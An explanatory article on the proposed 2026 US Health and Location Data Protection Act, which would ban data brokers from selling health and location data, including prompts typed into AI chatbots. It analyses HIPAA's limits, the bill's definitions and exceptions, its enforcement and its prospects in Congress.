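# The US bill to ban the sale of health data entered into AI chatbots

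## Health questions put to chatbots, and why medical privacy law does not cover them

The Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict the sale of Americans' health and location data, including what they type into AI chatbots. Representative Mary Gay Scanlon, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9482 on June 25, 2026, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S. 4946, on July 13. The bill would bar data brokers from selling such data and bar anyone else from selling it to them. Unlike earlier versions, it names prompts to an AI system as health data.

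A data broker is generally a company that trades in data about people, often people who have never dealt with it, though the bill defines the term more narrowly. Warren's office values the industry at $300 billion, according to eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would write the bill's detailed rules and enforce them. The bill deals with what happens to the information people give chatbots, and does not address the separate dispute over whether chatbots give good medical advice.

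OpenAI said in January 2026 that, by its own count, more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health or wellness questions every week. These questions cover diet and exercise as well as illness. According to eWeek, people also tell chatbots about their symptoms, their prescriptions and test results they don't understand.

In the same month, the companies began asking users for their medical records. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, publicly urged people to use it for medical diagnosis. He had said in a video that "you can upload your X-rays or MRI images to Grok." OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health and encouraged users to upload their medical records to it. The Verge, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Law proposed to ban AI companies from selling your health data*, described it as a sandboxed tab within ChatGPT, walled off from the rest of the service, that OpenAI deemed more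 secure. Days later, Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare, a "HIPAA-ready" tool for individuals and for hospitals and other health providers.

An uploaded record gives a company more information than a typed question does. Someone who asks what metformin is for may be a diabetic, a diabetic's daughter or a pharmacy student. A lab report usually includes a name, a date of birth, the date of the test and the doctor who ordered it, so the company has much less to guess.

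### Whom HIPAA binds

Most Americans associate medical privacy with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. *Explaining HIPAA* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Congress mainly wanted to keep insurance coverage portable between jobs, standardize electronic billing and fight fraud, and that privacy was a secondary aim. Partly because of that origin, the law's privacy rules bind the organizations that provide care, pay for it or process the bills, along with their contractors.

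Whether HIPAA protects a piece of health information depends first on who holds it. The law directly binds covered entities, which are health plans, claims clearinghouses (firms that convert bills from one electronic format to another) and nearly every doctor, hospital and pharmacy, because nearly all of them bill electronically. It also binds business associates, which handle health information on behalf of a covered entity, such as a company that stores a hospital's records or sends out its bills. If the holder is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, HIPAA does not protect the information, however intimate it is. If the holder is either one, HIPAA protects information that identifies a person and concerns their health, their care or the payment for it.

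HIPAA sets fairly strict limits on the sale of patient records by the organizations it covers. A hospital may use a patient's records for treatment and billing without asking each time, but to sell them in identifiable form it generally needs a valid authorization. This is a signed permission that must describe the information, name who will release it and who will receive it, state the purpose, and give an expiry date or event. If the holder will be paid for the information, the authorization must also disclose that. Clicking "I agree" under a long set of terms does not meet these requirements. The Warren–Scanlon bill uses the same form of permission for one of its exceptions. HIPAA still has a large exception, since a covered entity may sell records once it has removed the identifying details to the standard the rules set.

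*A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, an article by the legal scholar Gary Hsuanyu Liu for the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, uses a prescription list to show the limits of HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law. In the example, the list has three drugs, one of them for opioid dependence. HIPAA applies to the pharmacy that fills the prescriptions because it is a health care provider, so the pharmacy cannot sell the list with the patient's name attached without the patient's signed authorization.

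Now the patient types the same three drugs into a discount app to look for coupons. The app's maker neither provides nor pays for care, and it works for the patient, not the pharmacy, so HIPAA does not apply to its copy. Liu gives the example of GoodRx, which runs such an app. GoodRx shared users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook and Google after promising not to, and in 2023 the FTC fined it $1.5 million under consumer protection law. HIPAA "was never in play," Liu writes, because it never applied to the company.

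That evening the patient photographs the three labels and asks a chatbot whether the drugs are safe to take together. The chatbot company may now hold more information than either of the other two organizations, because people tell chatbots about their circumstances, such as how long they have been in treatment or whether their employer knows. Even so, HIPAA does not apply to it or to the app's maker, so federal medical privacy law restricts only one of the three organizations that hold the patient's list of drugs.

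Each copy of the list has its own legal status. After the patient shares the list elsewhere, the pharmacy still has duties for its own copy, but those duties do not apply to the shared one. Senator Bill Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act, or HIPRA, would change this by making protection depend on what the information is instead of who holds it.

### The same chatbot inside and outside a hospital

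A chatbot company can come under HIPAA only by handling patient data for an organization HIPAA already binds. If a hospital, which is a covered entity, pays an AI company for a tool that summarizes patients' charts and drafts replies to their messages, the company becomes its business associate. The hospital must have a written contract with the company before sending it any records. The contract must limit what the company may do with the data and require it to protect the data, report breaches to the hospital, and return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if that is feasible. The company is also directly accountable for much of this to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA.

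No such arrangement applies when a patient asks the same model the same question from a personal account at home, even if the software and the data center are identical. The company is then serving a member of the public, who is not a covered entity, so answering the patient's health questions does not make the company a business associate.

This is why the label "HIPAA-ready" means less for a consumer than it seems to. It means that a hospital could use the product legally, given the right contract and settings. HHS does not certify software as HIPAA-compliant, and the label does not bring a consumer's data under HIPAA when no covered institution is involved. The distinction is easy to miss with Claude for Healthcare because, as The Verge describes it, one product name covers both individuals and hospitals. When a hospital uses it under a business associate contract, HIPAA covers the patients'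 data. A person who uploads a scan on their own has only the protections in the company's terms and any that consumer law adds. Those terms may be good, and the safeguards built for hospitals may benefit everyone, but the company can usually change its terms, unlike HIPAA.

### The November 2026 rule on sending records to apps

Until recently, giving a chatbot a full medical history was tedious for patients. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports the experience of Kristen Valdes, who runs the health data company b.well Connected Health. At a conference session on whether patient data could "unleash AI," she said she had to use more than 40 separate portals to keep up with the care of her daughter, who has a rare disease and doctors in several states.

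HHS announced a final rule on November 16, 2026, that should make the job easier. The rule, which the department proposed in January 2021, appeared in the Federal Register on November 19 and takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Most organizations then have 180 days to comply, and Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, gives the deadline as July 19, 2027.

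The rule cuts the time a covered entity has to answer a patient's request for records from 30 calendar days to 15, with a single 30-day extension (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). *HIPAA 15-Day Access Rule*, HIPAA Path's guide for compliance officers, adds that the clock keeps running even if the hospital needs to clarify what the patient wants. It also says that hospitals may not force every request through a portal, demand unreasonable proof of identity, or charge for access over the internet. The change that matters most for chatbots, also described in the guide, lets a patient tell a hospital to send an electronic copy of their records to a personal health app of their choice. The hospital must do so if it can produce the records in the form the app needs.

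According to Pennic, the rule defines a personal health application as a consumer-directed app that no covered entity or business associate manages. His examples are tools from Medicare's app library and apps on a national network for exchanging health records. ChatGPT Health appears to fit this definition because OpenAI offers it directly to the public. A chatbot in a hospital's own portal would not, because it operates on the hospital's behalf. Health Data Management points out that one technology company may offer both kinds of service, so knowing the company is not enough to tell which rules apply.

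When a patient sends records to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA does not protect the chatbot's copy. This follows almost directly from the definition, which covers only apps that no covered entity or business associate runs, and HIPAA binds only those organizations. The law firm Katten drew this conclusion from the 2021 proposal in *HHS Proposes Significant Changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, explaining that such an app does not act for a covered entity and "would not be subject to HIPAA's privacy and security obligations." The final definition keeps the feature Katten relied on, that the app does not act for a covered entity.

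The privacy group EPIC raised the same objection in 2020, when HHS issued an earlier rule to help patients move their records into apps. It warned that federal protection under HIPAA would end at the moment of transfer. EPIC's *New Rule Promotes Patient Access But Raises Privacy Concern* also quotes the head of the American Medical Association, who told regulators that the practices in question would "commoditize an individual's most sensitive information." HHS is more hopeful about the new rule, and told the GAO that the changes promote essential sharing of health information while continuing to protect its privacy and security. That fairly describes the hospital's side of the exchange, but it is much less convincing for the recipient's side, where HIPAA does not protect the information.

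Patients may not realize that medical privacy law no longer protects their data once they transfer it to a chatbot. In 2021 HHS asked for comments on whether providers and health plans should have to inform patients who request such a transfer. HIPAA Path now advises compliance officers to decide what they will tell patients about the limits of the hospital's responsibility once the data leave its systems. Careful hospitals will put that warning in plain words next to the button that sends the data, while others will put it in a privacy notice.

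### What protects the copy once it has left

Where HIPAA does not apply, the FTC is the main federal regulator. It can act against companies that deceive their customers, as it did with GoodRx, and in July 2026 it joined several states in an action against the telehealth company Hims & Hers over what it called deceptive and unlawful privacy practices. It also has a breach notification rule, which it expanded in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024) explains that the expanded rule covers health apps and similar technologies that HIPAA does not. The rule requires companies to notify people after a breach, which can include a disclosure the user did not authorize. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* has since withdrawn the commission's 2021 guidance on health apps, on the ground that the 2024 rule, which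 remains in effect, had superseded it.

State law may add further protection. HIPAA preempts, or overrides, state rules that conflict with it but leaves stronger state privacy protections in place. Washington and Nevada, for instance, have consumer health data laws that cover companies outside HIPAA.

Patients usually cannot sue under HIPAA because it gives them no private right of action, meaning a right to bring a case themselves without waiting for a government agency. HHS and state attorneys general bring the cases, and can do so only against organizations that HIPAA binds. The Warren–Scanlon bill would let individuals sue.

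Federal law already provides some recourse when a chatbot company breaks a promise about health data. It is harder to act against a company that openly reserves the right to pass on what its users upload, because that company has deceived nobody, and neither the FTC's deception cases nor its breach rule amounts to a general ban on selling health data.

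## What the Warren–Scanlon bill forbids, and whom it binds

The Warren–Scanlon bill would ban the part of the trade in health data that passes through data brokers. Section 2 sets out two prohibitions and three exceptions, and most of the hard cases depend on the definitions in Section 4. The bill would bar a chatbot company from selling its users' health questions to a data broker, but generally not from selling them directly to a life insurer.

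Scanlon's office published the text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026), as a draft stamped June 23, two days before she introduced it. The quotations below come from that draft, and the introduced bills could differ from it. Any differences in the Senate version are probably small, because the official record of the U.S. Senate's *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) lists the same length, 15 pages, and the same citations to the US Code. One of those citations, to a criminal statute on obscenity, is absent from the 2024 bill and appears in the draft only in the new definition of a data broker, so the Senate version almost certainly has that definition too.

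### A ban on sales by brokers and a ban on sales to them

Section 2(a) makes it unlawful for a data broker to "sell, resell, license, trade, transfer, share, or otherwise ..." a person's health data or location data. The ban applies whoever the recipient is, so a broker could not sell or give the data to an insurer, an advertiser, a police department or another broker. The FTC could add other categories of data that "address or reveal" a person's health or location.

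Section 2(b), new in 2026, forbids any person, including any company, to do the same things with the same data when the recipient is a data broker. It would bind a weather app, a pharmacy chain and a chatbot company. It is meant to cut off brokers' supply of data, while the first ban stops them from selling what they hold.

As the bill is worded, a seller can break section 2(b) without knowing that the buyer is a broker. New Jersey's broker law is narrower in this respect, since it covers companies that sell their own customers' data to brokers only if they do so knowingly. *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage* (Francis, 2026), a survey for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, describes New Jersey as the only state whose broker law also reaches such companies. Under the federal bill, a chatbot company would have good reason to ask every buyer what it planned to do with the data, because a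 buyer that resells it may be a broker.

Both bans apply to data "whether declared or inferred." A broker therefore may not sell the information that a woman is pregnant, whether she told an app or the broker worked it out from her purchases of folic acid and maternity clothes. Without these words, a broker could sell its guesses about people's health and argue that they were not medical facts.

### What counts as health data and location data

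The bill's definition of health data covers any past, present or future disability or health condition, physical or mental, and it names pregnancy and miscarriage. It also covers diagnosis and treatment, and a person's "search for, attempt to obtain, inquiry regarding, or receipt of" health information, services or supplies, including through "prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system."

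The U.S. Senate's *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2024* (2024), numbered S. 5462, had a shorter list, which covered searches for health services but not for health information or supplies. Someone who asks a chatbot what metformin is for wants information, so under the 2024 wording the question would have been health data only if it revealed somebody's condition. A company could have argued that it did not. Under the 2026 wording, the question is health data no matter who asks it.

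The bill defines an "artificial intelligence system" as any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part" using AI. This includes far more than chatbots, and would probably cover a search engine that writes AI summaries or a symptom checker with a small model inside it. The phrase "other information" covers the scans and lab reports that users upload. The bill does not mention the chatbot's replies, but it covers data that "reveal" an inquiry, and a reply about morning sickness reveals the question almost as clearly as the prompt does.

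The bill defines location data as data "capable of determining" where a person or their device is or was, and it sets no minimum precision. An IP address that places a user in a particular city might count, though a company could argue that a city is too vague to "determine" anyone's location. By contrast, a 2024 federal law on data sales to foreign adversaries protects location information only if it identifies a street or places someone within 1,850 feet.

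The bill leaves its most basic term, "data", largely to the FTC, which would have 180 days after enactment to define it. The definition must at least include information that someone can reasonably link to a specific person, or to a group of people who share a home or an internet address. A pseudonymous chat log, filed under a code instead of a name, is still easy to link to its author if she has mentioned her employer, her street and her due date. A count of how many users asked about morning sickness last month can't be linked to anyone. The FTC would have to decide how thoroughly a seller must remove identifying details from a log for the log to fall outside the definition.

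### Who is a data broker

The bill defines a data broker as an entity that, "for valuable consideration", makes available to another entity data about people that it "did not collect directly from such individuals." Valuable consideration means money or anything else of value.

A chatbot company collects prompts directly from the people who type them, so it is usually not acting as a data broker when it sells them. In that case, section 2(a) does not apply to it. Section 2(b) applies only if the buyer is a broker, so the company may sell the same conversations to a business that will use them and not resell them.

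The 2024 bill defined brokers more broadly, as anyone who gathered, bought, licensed or inferred information about people and then sold, licensed or traded it. A chatbot company that sold the conversations it collected would have been a broker, and the ban on sales by brokers would have stopped it from selling to anyone. Section 2(b) of the 2026 bill restores some of that coverage and in one respect goes further. An app maker that gives its users' locations to a broker for free, and never sells anything, would violate section 2(b) but would not have been a broker under the 2024 bill.

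Neither sponsor's press release gives a reason for the change. Francis explains that legislators tend to avoid the broader kind of definition because it would cover much of the economy. Many businesses sell data about their own customers, especially if "selling" includes sharing data for targeted advertising, but don't think of themselves as data brokers. Seven states have data broker laws, and each tries to exclude these first-party sales from its definition of a broker. The 2026 bill does the same. This is a problem because its most publicized addition concerns AI prompts, and the companies that hold most of those prompts collected them from their own users.

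The word "directly" will also cause trouble. Both sponsors' offices name weather and prayer apps as sources of brokers' data. A broker often gets this data by paying the app's maker to include the broker's own code, known as a software development kit, which sends information straight from the phone. The broker could then claim that it collected the data directly from the user, even though the user has never heard of the broker. California's rules close off this argument by requiring that the consumer intend to deal with the company, but the Warren–Scanlon bill has no such requirement. Texas has a definition much like the bill's, and Francis reports that its attorney general sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity in 2025 over driving data gathered with such code. The state alleged that Arity had not collected the data directly and should have registered as a broker. The bill's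 sponsors would need the same reading of "directly" for their bill to cover brokers that collect data this way.

On other points, a literal reading of the bill would cover more than the sponsors may have intended. If a man asks a chatbot about his mother's dementia and names her, the company receives data about her that it did not collect from her. If it then sells the conversation, it arguably becomes a data broker. Almost any large collection of chats would include conversations like this.

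A chatbot company that also resells marketing lists is a broker because of the lists. Section 2(a) forbids brokers to sell anyone's health data and makes no exception for data from their own customers. California treats a company as a broker only for information it gathered outside its dealings with the consumer, and the FTC might well do the same.

Inferences create the opposite risk. If a company infers from a user's questions that she is pregnant and sells only that conclusion, it did not exactly collect the conclusion from her. The company would answer that it collected all the information behind the conclusion. The 2024 definition avoided this dispute by including anyone who "infers" data and sells it.

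### A definition borrowed from a law on foreign adversaries

The new definition comes almost word for word from the *Protecting Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024*, which also contains the 1,850-foot limit. That act bars data brokers from making Americans' sensitive data available to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to anyone those countries control. The Warren–Scanlon bill keeps the act's list of verbs, payment requirement and direct-collection test, but removes the restriction to foreign buyers.

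The four exclusions come from the same act. Each takes a company out of the definition only "to the extent" that it is doing the excluded thing:

- sending a person's data where that person has asked it to go, as when an app forwards a scan to a doctor;
- offering a product or service for which "personally identifiable sensitive data" is not itself the product or service;
- reporting news or other matters of public interest;
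- making available information that is already open to the general public, for instance in a phone book or on an unrestricted website.

If a chatbot user posts a conversation about her miscarriage on an open web page, a company that copies the page and resells it could claim the last of these exclusions.

The 2026 bill omits two parts of the 2024 act. One is a fifth exclusion, for service providers, which are companies that handle data on another company's behalf and at its direction. The other is the definition of "personally identifiable sensitive data", a phrase the bill uses in its second exclusion without defining it. The 2024 act's definition lists 17 categories, from health conditions to calendar entries.

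Both omissions matter because of a problem in the original act that Swire (2024) identified in *White Paper on Clarifying Definitions*. Peter Swire is a privacy law professor at Georgia Tech, and the National Retail Federation, a trade group, funded his research. He imagines a firm, ServiceCo, that supplies payroll, cloud software or cybersecurity to a manufacturer. ServiceCo earns a fee and gives its client access to data about people, some of which it did not collect directly from them. It therefore meets every element of the definition of a data broker, though people would not ordinarily call it one. Under the 2024 act, it can usually rely on the exclusion for service providers, but not if even one of its clients is under a foreign adversary's control.

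The Warren–Scanlon bill has no such exception. A chatbot company that stores its conversations on another company's servers pays that company for access to them. If the hosting company were a data broker, storing the conversations there would violate section 2(b). The same question arises when a small health app sends each prompt to a larger company's model for an answer. The answer would then depend largely on whether the second exclusion applies because the customer is paying for storage or computing, not for the data. Swire finds that exclusion ambiguous, and clearer for sellers of physical goods than for sellers of services.

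The sponsors very likely don't want to outlaw cloud storage, and the FTC could deal with the problem in its rules. Past enforcement would give it little guidance. According to Francis, the commission warned 13 data brokers about the 2024 act in February 2026 but had brought no formal action under it by July. Restoring the exclusion for service providers would be safer than relying on the agency to interpret the bill sensibly.

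### The three exceptions

The exclusions narrow who counts as a broker. The bill's three exceptions permit particular acts even when a broker is involved.

The first exception is for conduct that HIPAA's privacy rules allow. It protects a data broker acting as a covered entity or a business associate. A claims clearinghouse, for example, could continue to pass on patient data that it did not collect from patients. The exception also preserves HIPAA-permitted sales of records stripped of identifying details.

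This exception covers only acts "by a data broker", although section 2(b) binds everyone. The wording dates from the 2024 bill, which bound only brokers. Suppose a hospital sends records to a billing contractor that meets the definition of a broker. The exception protects what the contractor does with the records, but it does not protect the hospital's act of sending them unless the hospital is also a broker. A court would probably try to avoid that result, and the second exclusion might allow it to. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the exception to any person whose conduct HIPAA permits.

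The second exception protects the publication of "newsworthy information of legitimate public concern." A newspaper could report that a candidate for office had concealed a serious illness, even if its source was a broker's file. The exception mentions only publication, so it would not obviously allow the broker to sell the file to the newspaper.

The third exception allows a disclosure if the person has given a valid authorization, the specific signed permission that HIPAA's rules describe. The FTC could adapt the authorization requirements to suit location data and companies outside medicine.

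One important adaptation would be to extend to chatbots the HIPAA rule that generally forbids a doctor to refuse treatment because a patient will not sign an authorization. That rule covers treatment, insurance and payment, but not chatbot subscriptions. Unless the FTC extended it, a chatbot company might be able to require users to sign an authorization before using its service. Users would at least see a separate form that named the data and the recipient, which is more than most privacy policies give them.

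### One prompt and five transfers

Suppose a woman using her own account tells a chatbot that she is eight weeks pregnant and asks which clinic near her office is open on Saturday. Her phone sends its position with the question. The prompt is health data both because it describes a pregnancy and because it asks about a health service. The phone's position is location data, and the mention of her office may be too. HIPAA does not protect any of this information.

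The table compares how the 2026 bill and the 2024 text treat five things that might happen next. "Legal" means only that the bill would allow the transfer. A state law or a promise in the company's privacy policy might still prohibit it.

| What happens to the prompt | 2026 bill | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot company sells it to a data broker | Illegal, section 2(b) | Illegal |
| The chatbot company sells it directly to a life insurer | Generally legal | Illegal |
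| The chatbot company uses it to choose which ads she sees | Legal | Legal |
| A data broker sells it to anyone | Illegal, section 2(a) | Illegal |
| Either company sells it with her valid authorization | Legal | Legal |

Both texts forbid a chatbot company from selling health data to a broker, but for different reasons. The 2024 text would have classed the company itself as a broker. The 2026 text forbids the transfer because the recipient is a broker, even if the company charges nothing.

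The new definition harms her most in the sale to the insurer. The insurer wants to know about the pregnancy when it sets her premium and has no plan to resell the information, so neither it nor the chatbot company is a broker in this transaction. If the insurer later sold the prompt to another firm, section 2(a) would apply because the insurer had not collected the data from her, but it would already have used the data by then.

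The company can use the prompt to show her an ad for prenatal vitamins without giving the vitamin maker her name or her question. Neither version of the bill restricts what a company does with data internally. If the company instead gave the advertiser a list of pregnant users, that would be a direct sale like the one to the insurer, and the 2026 bill would generally allow it. If it sent her details through an advertising exchange that passed them on to bidders for a fee, the exchange might be a broker, in which case sending them would be illegal.

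Similarly, Section 2(b) would have prohibited GoodRx's sharing of prescription data with Facebook and Google only if those two companies counted as data brokers. They could argue that they do not, because they let advertisers reach certain groups of people without handing over the data about them.

The ban on resale applies whether a broker bought the prompt before the law took effect, from a seller who ignored section 2(b), or from another company that had captured the conversation. It has no exception for police or other government buyers. Representative Pramila Jayapal, one of the House sponsors, cited sales that let the government "circumvent the Fourth Amendment" as a reason for supporting the bill. The Fourth Amendment generally requires officers to get a warrant from a judge for a search, and buying the data can let them avoid that step.

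An authorization makes the sale legal whoever the parties are, but it covers only the disclosure it describes. If the woman authorizes the chatbot company to sell her prompt to a broker, the broker needs authorization for its own sale to the insurer. The man who asked about his mother's dementia could sign for her only if he had legal authority to act on her behalf.

### Collecting data, buying it, and the date the bans begin

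The sponsors' offices describe the bill differently. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office says in *Warren, Scanlon to Renew Fight To Block Greedy Data Brokers* that the bill would ban brokers from "collecting, selling, or transferring" health and location data. Representative Mary Gay Scanlon's office mentions only selling and transferring in *Scanlon, Warren Introduce Legislation to Ban Sale of Americans’ Health and Location*. eWeek reported that the bill would also bar companies from buying the data.

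Scanlon's description matches the draft. Neither prohibition mentions collecting, buying or keeping data. A broker could still collect health data and analyze it for its own purposes, as long as it did not pass the data on. When a company violates section 2(b) by selling data to a broker, the broker does not violate it by buying. The bill would remove most of the profit from collecting such data, since a broker that cannot resell it has little use for it. A ban on collection would also protect people from a broker's carelessness, because hackers can steal whatever data a company keeps.

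The timing clause creates a further mismatch. The ban on sales by brokers, in section 2(a), would begin when the FTC issued its final rule or 180 days after enactment, whichever came first. The clause does not mention section 2(b), which bans sales to brokers. A federal law with no stated starting date normally takes effect on the day it becomes law, so the ban in section 2(b) could start up to six months before the one in section 2(a). Companies would have to comply with section 2(b) before the FTC had defined "data". The 2024 bill had an almost identical clause and only one prohibition, so the drafters most likely forgot to update the clause when they added section 2(b).

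### Three versions since 2022

Warren first introduced the bill in June 2022, shortly before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and ended the federal right to abortion. The HIPAA Journal's *Bill Seeks to Ban Data Brokers from Selling Health and Location Data* lists four cosponsors: Ron Wyden, Patty Murray, Sheldon Whitehouse and Bernie Sanders. That version already included the ban on sales by brokers, the three exceptions and $1 billion for the FTC. Warren and Wyden presented it as a response to the coming abortion bans, under which prosecutors might seek data from period-tracking apps and phones.

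Warren reintroduced the bill on December 10, 2024, with Sanders, Wyden and Whitehouse. Her office's *Warren, Sanders, Wyden, Whitehouse Renew Push to Protect Americans’ Sensitive Data* (2024) again focused on abortion, citing brokers' sale of data about clinic visits, and did not mention AI. That Congress had less than four weeks left, so the bill had almost no chance of a vote.

The same four senators sponsor the 2026 version, S. 4946, which the Senate referred to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on July 13. Scanlon sponsors the House version, H.R. 9482, with Jayapal, Nydia Velázquez, Adriano Espaillat and Rashida Tlaib. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on June 25. All the sponsors are Democrats except Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them.

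Scanlon's office names seven organizations that endorse the bill:

- the National Partnership for Women & Families
- Reproductive Freedom for All
- All* Above All
- the Guttmacher Institute
- the National Network of Abortion Funds
- the National Council of Jewish Women
- URGE: Unite for Reproductive & Gender Equity

Most of the listed groups work mainly on reproductive health and rights, and none specializes in digital privacy or AI. In her statement, Scanlon attacks "extremist Republicans" for trying to criminalize abortion, which may rally supporters but makes it harder for a Republican to join them.

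Congress moved quickly on the foreign-adversaries act, which defines a data broker in nearly the same way as H.R. 9482. By Swire's account, a member introduced the act on March 5, 2024, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it unanimously two days later, and the full House passed it unanimously on March 20. The president signed it on April 24 as part of a package that included aid to Ukraine and Israel. The same committee now has H.R. 9482. The earlier act, however, restricted sales to hostile governments and did not regulate brokers' domestic business.

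A domestic ban would affect many more companies, and the arguments against it don't depend on abortion politics. Francis points out that data brokerage helps to combat fraud and gives people access to financial services. He also warns that bans on selling location data could disrupt traffic analysis, disaster relief and business planning. The Warren–Scanlon bill is open to that objection because it defines location data so broadly and has no exceptions for such uses. The objection is weaker for health questions typed into a chatbot, because traffic planners don't need them.

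eWeek predicted a difficult path through Congress, and the bill made no visible progress over the summer. In August 2026 PolicySoup's *H.R. 9482 (119th)*, a page that follows the House bill, still had it at the committee stage with no hearings or amendments. Modern Action, another tracking site, listed the referral to committee as the latest action on the Senate version later that month.

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. The 2022 and 2024 versions both lapsed at the end of their Congresses. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the 120th Congress under new numbers, and committee work would start over. Reintroduction would at least let the drafters correct the starting date and the treatment of service providers.

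The elections of November 3, 2026 do not decide whether the bill is reintroduced. None of its four Senate sponsors was up for election, so any of them can introduce it again in January. All of the House sponsors' seats were on the ballot, but only one member is needed to introduce a House version.

The elections matter more for what happens afterward, because the majority party in each chamber chooses the committee chairs, who largely control which bills get a hearing. Republicans held both chambers throughout the 119th Congress. A friendlier majority would help, but it might not be enough. When Warren first introduced the bill in 2022, Democrats controlled both chambers and three of her cosponsors were committee chairs, but it did not become law.

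## How the bill would be enforced, and the free-speech objection

If Congress passed the Warren–Scanlon bill, the FTC, state attorneys general and private individuals could each sue violators in federal court. The table shows where they would sue and what they could win under Section 3 of the House draft.

| Who sues | Trial court | Civil penalties | Damages | Legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FTC | District of Columbia only | Yes | Yes, for the people harmed | Not listed |
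| A state attorney general | The federal district that includes the state capital | Yes | Yes, for the state's residents | Not listed |
| A private individual | District of Columbia, or wherever the violation took place or a defendant resides or does business | No | Yes | Yes |

Every appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, even if the case began in California. Unless the Supreme Court stepped in, that one court would decide what the bill means and whether it is constitutional.

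### Deletion, private suits and the time limit

Any of these plaintiffs could ask the judge to stop the sales and order "deletion of the relevant information," but such an order generally binds only the defendant. Suppose a chatbot company violates section 2(b) by selling a log of a woman's pregnancy questions to a broker. The judge can make the company delete its copy, but she has more to fear from the broker's copy. The broker broke no law by buying the log, and she would have no obvious claim against the broker until it passed the log on. Congress could close this gap by requiring buyers to delete whatever they bought in an illegal sale.

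A state attorney general would have to notify the FTC of a lawsuit, and could not sue a defendant while the FTC had a case pending against that defendant over the same violation. A cautious FTC could therefore delay a more aggressive state for years by suing first, though it could not delay private suits.

The private right of action would let anyone sue whose interest a violation has harmed or threatened, but two omissions may limit its usefulness. The draft sets no fixed sum per violation, so a woman whose pregnancy a broker disclosed would have to prove her losses from the sale or persuade the court to award punitive damages. The draft also doesn't restrict arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator and often rule out class actions. A chatbot company could put such a clause in its terms of use, though a broker that has never dealt with her usually could not rely on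 one.

Plaintiffs would have six years to sue from the day they gain "actual knowledge" of the facts. If a broker sells the woman's prompt in 2028 and she learns of it from a news report in 2036, she has until 2042. The generous limit makes sense because people rarely see any sign that a broker has sold their data. Companies will object that with no final deadline, they could never be sure an old sale was safe from a lawsuit.

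### A penalty based on the parent company's revenue

The maximum civil penalty is 15 percent of the previous 12 months' revenue of the violator's "ultimate parent entity", the company at the top of its corporate chain. A parent with revenue of $10 billion would face a penalty of up to $1.5 billion, a thousand times what GoodRx paid in 2023, even if the subsidiary that sold the data brought in only $5 million. An independent broker with revenue of $2 million would face at most $300,000.

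The European Union's general privacy law, by comparison, limits its heaviest fines for large companies to 4 percent of worldwide yearly revenue. The bill's figure is also a maximum, and judges would probably stay well below it in most cases. But it applies to "a violation", and the draft leaves unclear whether selling 10,000 people's records counts as one violation or 10,000. If each person's records count separately, selling seven people's records would put more than a year's revenue at risk. A court would surely try to avoid that result, if only because the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

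The draft does not require the violator to have known that it was breaking the law. The FTC's ordinary penalties for breaking its rules apply only if the company knew or should have known. Under the bill, a weather app that sold location data to a buyer it believed was not a broker could face the 15 percent penalty, though its good faith would be a strong argument for a small one.

### The FTC's budget and the 180-day deadline

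The bill would give the FTC $1 billion, which it could spend until September 30, 2035. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, its April 2026 request to Congress, lists its fiscal 2026 funding as $383.6 million. The new money would equal about two and a half years of funding at that level. Spread evenly over the nine fiscal years from 2027 to 2035, it would add $111 million a year, a 29 percent increase.

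If the FTC spent all of the bill's money on consumer protection, it could expand that work by about half. Its 2027 budget request sets aside $213.7 million and 583 staff for consumer protection. But the draft provides the money for "the work of the Commission" in general, so the FTC could legally spend most of it on merger cases. The sponsors said in their announcement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, that the Commission's work includes enforcing the bill. Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, that he needed a larger budget for expensive lawsuits and for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. MLex's *US FTC proposes flat budget in 2027 for antitrust, privacy enforcement* reported that the request would keep privacy enforcement spending essentially flat.

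Funding would do little to help the FTC meet its first deadline, because hiring takes months. Within 180 days of enactment, the agency would have to issue a final rule carrying out the bill and another defining "data". For each, it must publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the significant ones. If it allowed 60 days for comments, it would have about four months for everything else, including the hard question of when a chat log without a name can still be linked to its author. HHS proposed its latest HIPAA rule on sending records to apps in January 2021 and did not issue the final version until November 2026.

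The bill could also face problems like those of New Jersey's data broker law, which took effect in June 2026 and bans some sales of sensitive data. Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reports that regulators soon postponed the law's registration requirement until spring and agreed to consider complaints that the sales ban was unclear.

The FTC could probably meet the six-month deadline with a short rule that used definitions from HIPAA and state law, and the bill would let it add detail later. It is much less likely to finish a careful rule in that time. The ban on brokers' sales would begin on day 180 even if the FTC missed the deadline, and judges would then have only the draft's minimum definition of data. Companies that want to know what they may sell would therefore have the most reason to want the rule on time.

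### Who runs the FTC

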